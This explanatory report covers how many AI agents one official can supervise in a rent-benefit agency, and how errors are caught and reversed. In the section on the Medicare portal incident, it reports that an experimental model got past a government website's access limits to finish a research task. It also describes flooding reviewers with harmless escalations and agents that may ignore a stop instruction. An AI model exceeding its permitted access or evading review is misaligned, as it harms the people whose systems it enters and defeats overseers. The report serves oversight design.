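This schedule works only if the loops need help one at a time, the official notices each one immediately, and nothing else interrupts her. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *ON THE REDEFINITION OF FAN OUT METRIC FOR HUMAN ROBOT INTERACTIONS*, add that the standard estimate ignores false alarms. An escalation that needs no action still takes her time to check.

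Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run alone, but the results didn't match how people used the robots. Operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave it shorter tasks when they didn't trust it to solve small problems. An official who distrusts an agent will likewise check it well before the two hours are up.

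In office work, the larger difficulty is knowing when neglect time has ended. A robot that hits a tree stops moving, but an agent that confuses two tenants carries on with the next case. Its neglect time ends when it makes an error that somebody needs to correct, even if it doesn't escalate anything until much later. An agency that measures only the time between escalations will overestimate how long its agents can safely run unattended.

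### What happens when cases have to wait

Escalations don't arrive in turn. Several may come within a few minutes, followed by a quiet hour. The simplest way to allow for this is to treat them as a random queue. If all the loops together send λ escalations an hour and the official can resolve μ an hour, she is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of her time, and the average wait before she starts on a case is

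W = ρ/(μ − λ)

An official who spends six minutes on each case can resolve ten an hour. If each automated loop escalates 0.5 cases an hour, 14 loops escalate seven. She is then busy 70 percent of the time, and the average wait is 0.7/3 of an hour, or 14 minutes.

| Loops | Escalations per hour | Time the official is busy | Average wait | Cases that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | Under 1% |
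| 14 | 7 | 70% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| 17 | 8.5 | 85% | 34 minutes | 19% |
| 19 | 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 58% |
| 20 | 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

Going from 14 loops to 19 adds about a third to the official's work but makes the average wait eight times as long. With 19 loops, she is occupied 95 percent of the time and has little spare time to catch up, so she takes hours to clear the backlog from one busy spell.

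The fan-out formula gave a limit of 21 loops, yet this queue breaks down at 20. In the formula, a loop stops while it waits for help, whereas in the queue the agent puts the difficult case aside and continues with other households, some of which it also escalates. If the agents did stop, 19 loops would wait only about 15 minutes on average, but each would be idle for about a tenth of the time, so an agency that wants to get through its caseload will probably let them continue.

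The calculation also assumes that escalations arrive independently and at a steady average rate, and that most cases take the official less than six minutes but a few take much longer. It assumes that she works alone, takes cases in order of arrival and has no breaks or other duties.

She also has to be at work whenever the agents are running. If the 14 loops run through the 16 hours when the office is closed, she will find about 112 cases in the morning, which is more than 11 hours of work. Seasonal peaks also lengthen the wait. Suppose the agents escalate 4,700 renewals a year, a tenth of those that continue. If these are spread over 1,800 working hours, she is busy 26 percent of the time and the average wait is about two minutes. If half of them arrive within two months, she is busy 78 percent of the time in those months and the average wait is about 22 minutes.

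*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, uses the same kind of queue and concludes that an agency can't set its escalation rule separately from its staffing. If the rent-benefit agency made its agents more cautious, so that each escalated 0.7 cases an hour instead of 0.5, the 14 loops would keep the official busy 98 percent of the time and the average wait would rise to almost five hours.

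The wait also matters only relative to how long an action remains reversible. A two-hour queue is acceptable when an official has eleven days to restore a benefit before the next payment date, but not when the payment file goes out at five o'clock that day. *SARC* requires the system to deny the action if nobody can review it in time. A benefits agency needs to define "deny" carefully, because blocking a termination keeps the household's payments going, but blocking a renewal could stop them. The safer default is to continue the payment at the current amount until an official is free.

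This proposal is theoretical and contains no data from an office. It also suggests that waiting is a smaller problem for the rent benefit than for a drone, because most of the agency's deadlines are days away. The official's limited attention may matter more.

### Why real limits are lower

Olsen and Wood divide each intervention into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling that robot's situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. If opening and rereading a household's file adds two minutes to the official's six, the fan-out ceiling falls from 21 to 16.

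To test their ideas, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. On average, people kept only 1.5 of the simplest robots active at once, but 5.1 of the robots that could plan a route around obstacles. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.1. It fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when a lower screen resolution meant people had to scroll. The limit therefore depended on the robot, the task and the screen.

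People can also lose track of what is happening, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The researchers measured how long a drone in need of help waited because its operator was busy with another, and how long it waited because the operator hadn't noticed.

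Delays because operators hadn't noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for delays in the queue. Cummings and Mitchell added these waits (WT) to the formula, which became NT/(IT + WT) + 1. This lowered their estimates of how many drones one person could control by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software the operators used. In the rent-benefit example, four minutes of waiting per intervention would reduce the ceiling from 21 loops to 13.

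The smallest reduction, 36 percent, came from the most automated version, which is close to on-the-loop oversight. In that version, the computer announced that it was about to arm or fire a weapon, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto it. Another version warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. An agency could cause the same problem by filling an official's screen with recommendations.

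Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying their figures to other fields. The direction of the effect has more support. *Modeling Workload Impact* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that when operators were busier, their lapses in attention kept vehicles waiting longer. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. That corresponds to 14 loops in the rent-benefit example, though nobody has shown that the same threshold applies to caseworkers.

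Having too little to do also causes trouble. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce situation awareness, as overload can. If the agents escalate only two cases a day, the official has time to look for errors they don't escalate, but she probably won't keep watching closely when nothing seems to go wrong.

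Over months and years she may also lose the skill she needs. Mitchell and colleagues connect AI agents with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more the machine does, the less practice the operator gets, yet she has to take over when the machine can't cope. An official who has worked 2,000 renewals herself can recognize an odd wage record, but a successor who has handled only escalations may never have learned what a normal one looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and preserving their ability to do the work themselves.

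### When many loops fail together

The queue calculation assumes that problems in one loop are independent of problems in the others. In practice, all 14 agents probably use the same model, instructions and wage file, so a change in one employer's file format can cause problems in all of them on the same morning.

If the 14 loops each escalate one case at once, the official reaches the last one after 78 minutes, even if nothing else arrives. If they escalate the cases of all 400 tenants who work for that employer, she has 40 hours of work. One correction to the file would settle most of those cases, so she needs to be able to see that they have a common cause, and she needs the authority to pause every loop that uses the file.

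A shared failure does more harm if the agents don't detect it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studied a system in which a weaker model could escalate programming tasks to a stronger one. As confidently wrong answers became more common, accuracy fell and the weaker model escalated less often. A drop in escalations can therefore mean that the agents have improved or become overconfident. The stronger model also tended to fail the tasks that the weaker one failed, which limits how much an agency could gain by having one model supervise another. The experiment used one pair of models on one kind of task, so the size of these effects elsewhere is unknown.

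Replacing the model can immediately change the official's workload. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compared how confident models had to be before they acted without asking a person. Two models from the same family, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, differed by 38 percentage points, and a model's size didn't predict its threshold. The tests used simple yes-or-no predictions, and the researchers could correct the models' behavior, for example by telling them what errors and reviews cost and letting them reason for longer. The agency still has to measure the escalation rate on its own cases every time it changes the model.

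Making agents escalate almost every action could make oversight less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modeled a reviewer who gets more tired with each request and becomes more likely to approve the next one without properly checking it. In the model, safety was highest when the system escalated only some of its actions, and it declined beyond that point. An attacker who can trigger hundreds of harmless escalations could therefore tire the reviewer before the harmful one arrives. The result comes from a model of fatigue, not from observing people, so agencies can't use it to determine their best escalation rate.

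### How many AI agents do people supervise now?

The best recent evidence comes from software developers. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at their own research organization who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three agents. The most each developer had supervised directly ranged from three to eight, although one described giving small, isolated tasks to 20 agents in the cloud. A developer who ran five or six said he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

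These numbers are low partly because the agents write faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (fragments of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. A developer can't follow even one agent's full output as it appears. The developers interviewed missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and forgot which agent was doing what.

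Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps people plan the work, shows the state of every agent on one screen and flags those that are waiting. Sixteen developers did short tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A good dashboard can let a person run more agents without improving her ability to correct them.

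Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people but in less depth. It analyzes how customers use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

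Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users stay in the loop by approving each step, while experienced users move onto the loop, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. In about a third of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. Most of the testers in Anthropic's later experiment failed to refuse a plainly dangerous command.

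In the same data, most unsupervised work was still short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes the previous autumn to over 45 minutes by January 2026. If a developer needs 45 seconds to read a result and reply, the fan-out formula implies that she can supervise two agents working at the median turn length. An agency can't assume a neglect time of two hours just because some agents can run that long.

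Like developers, officials have to judge fluent work that arrives faster than they can read it, and they lose time when they switch between tasks. Officials might manage more agents than developers, because one rent-benefit renewal is much like the next, while a developer may go from a database fault to the color of a button.

In other respects, developers have an easier job:

- They write the task themselves, so they know what the agent should achieve. An official supervises decisions about strangers.

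- They can often run a test that shows whether the code works. No such test reveals that a wage record belongs to another tenant.

- They can usually restore an earlier version of the code. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its general programming service were irreversible, and almost half of those actions were software work. A late rent payment is much harder to undo.

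- They choose how many agents to run and can close one when they feel overloaded. An official's manager usually sets her workload.

Other research on developers has similar limits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, who mostly gave agents small tasks that they could easily review afterwards. None of these studies observed officials. Their figures of three to eight agents give an agency reason to doubt that one official can actively supervise 50, but they don't establish the right number.

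### Who is accountable when one person supervises hundreds?

Suppose the agency assigns one official to supervise 300 loops. If each loop escalates 0.5 cases an hour, she receives 150 cases an hour but can resolve only ten. The agency would need at least 22 officials to keep each busy no more than 70 percent of the time.

One official could handle the escalations from 300 loops only if each loop escalated a case about once every 43 hours, or roughly once a working week. Even then, she could not watch the rest of the work. If every loop processed 20 households a day, she would have 4.5 seconds per household in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, even with no escalations to handle. She might be able to set limits and read totals, but for almost every household she would be over the loop rather than on it.

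It would be unfair to hold her responsible for an error that she had no realistic chance of finding. She should be responsible for the cases that reached her, the warnings she saw and the loops she could have paused. Whoever assigned 300 loops to one person should answer for the errors this made impossible to catch. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues think that developers, the organizations that deploy AI agents and the people who use them should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all of it currently falls on users.

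The decision to end a household's benefit is the agency's, and the household should be able to challenge it without first working out whether the official, her manager or the software vendor was at fault. Inside the agency, though, the division of blame affects behavior. If the official takes the blame for everything, her manager has little reason to stop adding loops.

The supervising official should be able to pause loops without asking permission when her queue exceeds the agreed limit, and the agency should record her warning. If a manager restarts the loops without adding staff, the record shows who accepted the risk.

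### A staffing rule an agency could defend

A fixed ratio, such as one official for every 20 loops, is easy to write into a policy but doesn't mean much. The agency could comply by giving each agent twice as many households and halving the number of loops, although the official's work would stay the same. A rule based on her workload is harder to evade:

maximum loops = share of her time available for escalations × cases she can resolve per hour ÷ escalations per loop per hour

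With 70 percent of her time available, the limit is 0.7 × 10/0.5, or 14 loops. Her other duties also come out of that 70 percent. If she spends a fifth of her day on appeals and checks of completed cases, half the day is left for escalations, and the limit falls to ten loops.

The agency should measure the inputs in its own pilot at the busiest time of year. The time per case has to include opening the file, contacting the household if necessary and recording the reason. It should come from officials who resolved the cases correctly, because rushing makes an official's capacity look higher. The 70 percent limit, borrowed from vehicle operators, is a reasonable starting point until the agency has evidence about its own staff. If a second official finds more mistakes in cases resolved during busy hours, the limit is too high.

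For each kind of action, the agency should also compare the wait for an official with the time left to reverse the action. The average wait is not enough for this comparison because some cases wait much longer. With 14 loops the average is 14 minutes, but about two of the 56 cases in an eight-hour day wait longer than an hour. If an action becomes irreversible within an hour, the agency can require approval beforehand or hold the action until an official is free.

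Sharing a queue between officials shortens waits. If two officials take cases from the same 28 loops, each is still busy 70 percent of the time, but the average wait falls from 14 minutes to about six, because one can take the next case while the other is stuck on a hard one. Sharing also keeps the loops supervised when one official is ill. Each case needs a clear owner, however, or both officials may assume that the other has dealt with it.

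The rule doesn't cover failures that affect many loops at once, since no agency can employ enough people to resolve hundreds of sudden escalations one at a time. An agency can instead rehearse such a failure, for example by feeding a wage file in the wrong format to a test copy of the system. The rehearsal would show how long the official takes to recognize the common cause and stop the loops, and what happens to payments in the meantime.

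To keep up her skills, the official also needs time to work some cases without the agent. A manager may see those hours as spare capacity in the staffing figures and want to fill them with more loops, so the agency should write the hours into the rule as part of her job.

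## How can a supervisor find and stop errors without seeing every case?

An official who supervises 14 agents sees few cases beyond those they escalate. Households whose files she never reads depend on other controls to catch errors. Each of these controls misses some errors, as one mistake at the rent-benefit agency illustrates.

Suppose the law lets the agency's agent reduce a benefit without approval. In April the agency installs a new version of the agent's model. On April 20, the agent finds a wage record showing that Ana Reyes earned $1,900 at Lakeside Hotel in March. A tenant named Ana Reyes receives $600 a month toward her rent, and the agent cuts this to $400 from May 1. But the hotel employee is a different Ana Reyes. The old version would have referred the case to an official because the wage record has no date of birth, but the new one doesn't.

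### Permissions and escalation rules

The agent has permission to read the wage file and change a monthly payment, but not to end a benefit or change a bank account. It also needs approval to cut any benefit by more than half. These limits prevent some of the worst mistakes, even when nobody is watching. They didn't help Ms. Reyes, whose benefit fell by only a third. A limit of a quarter would have sent her case to an official, along with many correct reductions.

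The agency's escalation rule requires the agent to ask an official if the names match but the dates of birth differ. If a date is blank, the rule doesn't apply, so the agent goes ahead. Rules like this catch only the problems that someone thought of beforehand. Telling the agent to escalate whenever it is unsure wouldn't catch this error either, because here the agent is confident and wrong. A better rule would let the agent act only if both dates are present and match, so that a blank date also leads to escalation. The agency can't be this strict about every field, since each escalation takes up the official's limited time.

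### Logs and alarms

For each case, an action log should list the records the agent opened, the details it matched, the change it made, the time, and the versions of the model and rules in use. The log doesn't prevent Ms. Reyes's reduction, but the agency will need it to find other households with the same problem.

US agencies have some discretion over whether to keep such logs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 21, 2026) covers audit trails, which are logs of what people ask an AI system and what it returns. An audit trail becomes a federal record if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation, but not merely because the AI system retains it.

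An agency has to save an AI agent's log before it knows that it will need to investigate. A vendor may hold the only copy, and the National Archives says an agency hasn't necessarily "received" information that sits on an outside platform. Agencies are also allowed to destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create another record, as soon as the later record exists. An agency might treat the agent's notes on a wage match as intermediary records and delete them once it has written to the tenant.

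A good argument against that reading is that the National Archives counts reliance on material in a decision as a reason to treat the material as a record, and expects agencies' policies to protect the rights of the people affected. But the five common uses of AI it lists, such as drafting a document or summarizing a meeting, don't include an agent that acts on cases. An agency should therefore decide in writing that its agents' action logs are records, copy them out of the vendor's system, and keep them for at least as long as a household can appeal or the agency can demand money back.

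Alarms use these logs to warn an official when a total leaves its usual range. Suppose the agency normally reduces about 50 benefits a week. The number varies by chance, so the agency sets the alarm at 72 to avoid frequent false alarms. If a faulty wage file led the agents to reduce 400 benefits overnight, the alarm would alert the official at once. But the new model adds only two wrong reductions a week, and nobody notices the increase from 50 to 52. Even with a running total, the agency would need more than two years to distinguish that increase from chance by the same standard.

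A narrower count would work much better, but someone has to think of making it. If reductions that rely on a wage record without a date of birth rose from one a week to three, the running total would stand out within about three weeks.

### The Medicare portal incident

An error can also go undiscovered for months because nobody reads the logs. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model opened non-public files on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government neither ran nor supervised the agent.

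Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI, while training and evaluating a model, asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it found a way to make a government website's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The task was harmless and the website was meant to limit access, but neither prevented this. Limits on an agent's access are reliable only if the systems it can reach enforce them.

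The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released in November.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
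| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the weakness and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found the access only when it reviewed past runs after the separate attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It then took about four weeks to notify the government, and sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have responded better in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government's own systems had also missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

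The known harm was limited because the portal held aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records. In its September email, OpenAI also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this. But by the end of the month, OpenAI said the model had accessed credentials, Anews reported. An agency that relies on a vendor's summary can therefore underestimate an incident, so it needs its own logs to check the summary.

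If the rent-benefit agency also took 88 days to discover its fault, about 25 households would have lost part of their benefit by then.

### How many cases should officials check?

Sampling review can find errors that no rule or alarm anticipated, because officials recheck completed cases even if nothing looks wrong. If a share p of all cases is wrong, the chance that a randomly chosen case is right is 1 − p. The chance that n such cases are all right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

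1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to an agency with 500,000 cases a year, about the number of truck inspections in the Transportation Department's example. It assumes rechecking a case takes 30 minutes.

| Error rate | Errors per year | Cases to check for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 | 149 | 75 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 299 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 2,995 | 1,498 |

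The number of cases a supervisor has to check hardly depends on the size of the caseload. A sample of 299 works about as well for 50,000 cases as for 500,000. But the number depends heavily on the error rate, so an agency with a very accurate agent has to check many more cases to find out what still goes wrong.

Finding an error is also much easier than measuring the error rate. If officials find three errors in a sample of 299 cases, their best estimate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. At 500,000 cases a year, that means about 1,000 to 14,500 errors. Officials can conclude from the sample that the agency has a problem, but they would need a larger one to tell whether a repair has halved the error rate.

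The formula works only if the official recognizes every error in the sample. If she recognizes only 60 percent of them, she has to check about 500 cases instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding one.

Errors concentrated in a small group are harder to find. Suppose 2 percent of the rent-benefit agency's 50,000 households, or 1,000, have a wage record without a date of birth. A random sample of 299 households would include about six of these households. If the agent attached the wrong person's wages to 100 of the 1,000, the error rate would be 10 percent in this group but only 0.2 percent overall. The sample would have a 45 percent chance of including at least one of these errors.

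The agency can solve this by dividing the cases into groups and sampling each one, which is called stratified sampling. Checking 29 households from the affected group gives a 95 percent chance of finding an error. To calculate the overall error rate, the agency must weight each group's rate by its share of the caseload, because otherwise the extra cases from a risky group would make the overall rate too high.

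An agency can stratify its sample only by information it has recorded, and it may not know beforehand which groups matter. It could reasonably stratify by the type of evidence, the household's language, disability, and how the agent matched the records. It should also draw a purely random sample, in case errors are concentrated in a group that nobody considered.

Sampling mostly protects households whose cases come after a fault is found. If officials check 299 of the 50,000 cases, Ms. Reyes has a 0.6 percent chance of being among them. Spread evenly over the year, that is about six checks a week, so a new fault could continue for months before it appears in the sample. The agency should therefore check extra cases soon after it changes the model, the data or the rules.

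### The German tax model

German tax law combines random checks with three other safeguards. Since 2017, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code has allowed tax authorities to automate assessments, including corrections and withdrawals, according to the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems*.

Section 88(5) lets tax offices use a risk management system, which is software that selects returns for closer examination. The English text in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* sets four minimum conditions:

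- Random selection must give officials a sufficient number of cases to review comprehensively.

- Officials must review the cases that the system picks out as needing review.

- Officials must be able to select cases for comprehensive review themselves.

- The authorities must regularly review whether the system is meeting its objectives.

The first three conditions can find different errors. Risk-based selection finds returns that fit a known pattern, such as an unusually large deduction. Random selection can also reveal problems outside those patterns, and an official's own selection can draw on information the software doesn't have. In the rent-benefit office, an official who has heard two tenants complain about wages from the same hotel could pull every case that involves that hotel. The fourth condition is meant to make the authorities act on what these checks reveal about the system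 as a whole.

German officials still handle most income tax returns. The automated share of assessments rose from 12.9 percent in 2022 to 14.3 percent in 2023 and 16.7 percent in 2024, according to federal government figures in the Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). Paper forms explain only a small part of the manual handling, since taxpayers filed 81 percent of income tax returns electronically in 2024. The German rules are a useful legal model, but they haven't yet been tested in a system where officials see almost no cases.

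The Fiscal Code also doesn't say how many random cases are "sufficient", and it can't ensure that officials review them well. Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, found that tax offices were handling the randomly selected cases poorly. According to the ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the state's finance ministry declined to create quality assurance teams because it saw no evidence from the states that such teams helped. The auditors replied that only one state had these teams, so nobody should have expected such evidence.

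The ministry later addressed the problem at a managers' conference and in training courses. The ORH concluded that this largely met its concerns, but its follow-up contains no figures on whether the reviews improved. Their quality matters because careless reviews of a random sample make the whole system look more accurate than it is.

Two other features of the German model need care if a benefits agency copies it. According to the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, the authorities keep the technical details of the risk systems secret. This makes the filters harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they are fair. The chapter also describes the systems as meant to prevent tax evasion, and a filter built for that purpose may not flag people who have paid too much. The rent-benefit agency would need risk rules that flag both households it has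 overpaid and households like Ms. Reyes's, which lost money on weak evidence.

### Planted test cases

An agency can estimate how often the agent is wrong by checking a sample of its decisions. It can also test how often its officials notice errors by planting cases to which it already knows the answer.

Airports test X-ray screeners with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software displays a message that the image was a test. The airport can then calculate how many of the planted threats each screener catches. Real threats are too rare to provide this measure.

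In an experiment published in 2013, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags. Like other people who search for rare targets, the screeners missed a larger share of the threats when few bags contained one. They did better in a low-threat round after a round with many threats and immediate feedback. Planted cases might therefore improve officials' attention as well as measure it.

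ABC News reported in 2015 that US investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 undercover tests of whole checkpoints. Ordinary records wouldn't have revealed this failure rate, because they don't include weapons that screeners miss.

The rent-benefit agency could add 60 invented, incorrect terminations a year to the 3,000 real ones that its official reviews. If she rejects 36 of the 60, she catches about 60 percent of this kind of error, though with so few tests the true figure could be anywhere from a little under half to about 70 percent. The agency should also record how often she rejects correct terminations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every invented case.

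The invented cases have to look real, and the payment system must block them in case an official approves one. Officials should know that the agency plants cases, but not which ones. Even then, the result may overstate how well officials normally catch errors, because the extra errors could make them more alert.

Planted cases can also test the agent. The agency could have found the fault before installing the update if it had given the new model an invented tenant with a common name and a wage record without a date of birth. Planted cases can reveal only errors that someone can imagine, whereas random sampling can also find unexpected ones.

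### Stopping the agent and reversing its work

Suppose the agency takes a stratified sample after the update. In mid-July, 12 weeks after the agent cut Ms. Reyes's benefit, an official rechecks her case and finds that she never worked at the hotel. The fault still causes two wrong reductions a week, so the official has to stop it.

She needs to be able to pause a single case, one kind of action or every agent. Here she pauses all reductions that depend on wage matches and lets renewals continue. If she could only shut everything down, she might hesitate, because preventing a few wrong reductions would mean delaying thousands of renewals. The pause should work by withdrawing the agent's access to the payment system, because the agent may not follow an instruction to stop.

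Stopping the agent doesn't recall what it has already sent. The August payment file may be at the bank and letters may be in the mail, so the agency has to be able to stop the payments and letters separately. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo its earlier actions. Services Australia took the Medicare portal offline on the day its staff confirmed the weakness, almost three months after the agent had opened the files.

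To reverse completed cases, the agency first has to find them. With a good action log, it can search the reductions made since the update for those that relied on a wage record without a date of birth. At three a week for 12 weeks, there would be 36 such cases, of which about 24 are wrong. Rechecking all 36 at 30 minutes each takes 18 hours. Without the log, officials would have to recheck all of the roughly 620 reductions from those weeks, which would take about 310 hours.

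The agency should then restore the benefits and pay what it owes without waiting for the households to ask. Ms. Reyes has lost $200 in each of three months, so the agency owes her $600, though that won't cover any late fees or undo an eviction. The agency also has to correct the false income figure in any records it has sent to other agencies, or one of them could cut another benefit for the same reason.

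The law can make errors easier to reverse. When a German tax office can't audit a return right away, it may issue the assessment with a "review proviso" that leaves the case open for a later audit, according to the Bundestag's research service. If benefit decisions stayed open in the same way, the agency could correct underpayments, but it could also demand money back from a family that has already spent it on rent. A fairer rule would allow corrections in the household's favor at any time but set a short deadline for corrections against it.

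### Why appeals miss most errors

Ms. Reyes could have found the error in April if the agency's letter had mentioned the wages from Lakeside Hotel, because she would have known they weren't hers. An appeal can use knowledge that neither the agent nor the official has, so it can catch an error that passed every earlier control.

But many people with a good case never appeal. Some don't open the letter or can't tell from it what went wrong. Others miss the deadline, assume the agency is right, or fear that complaining will put the rest of their benefit at risk. Households that are overpaid have little reason to appeal.

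Suppose the fault continues for a full year and the agent wrongly reduces 100 benefits. If 60 households realize that something is wrong, 20 of them appeal and 15 win, the agency records 15 errors. With about 2,700 reductions that year, the error rate appears to be 0.6 percent but is actually 3.7 percent.

The number of appeals can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's accuracy. Clearer letters may lead more people to appeal even if the agent makes fewer mistakes. If officials start correcting errors over the phone, appeals may fall although the agent is no more accurate. The households that appeal are not a random sample, since people who find official letters easy to understand, or have someone to help them, are more likely to succeed in appealing.

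The agency can estimate how many errors appeals miss by rechecking reductions that nobody appealed. In this example, a random sample of 299 would contain nine or ten errors.

After a successful appeal, the agency should also look for similar cases, which the Australian department failed to do under Robodebt. If Ms. Reyes had won an appeal within four weeks and the agency had then fixed the fault and searched its log, it would have found about eight wrong reductions, and the other 16 households would not have lost money.
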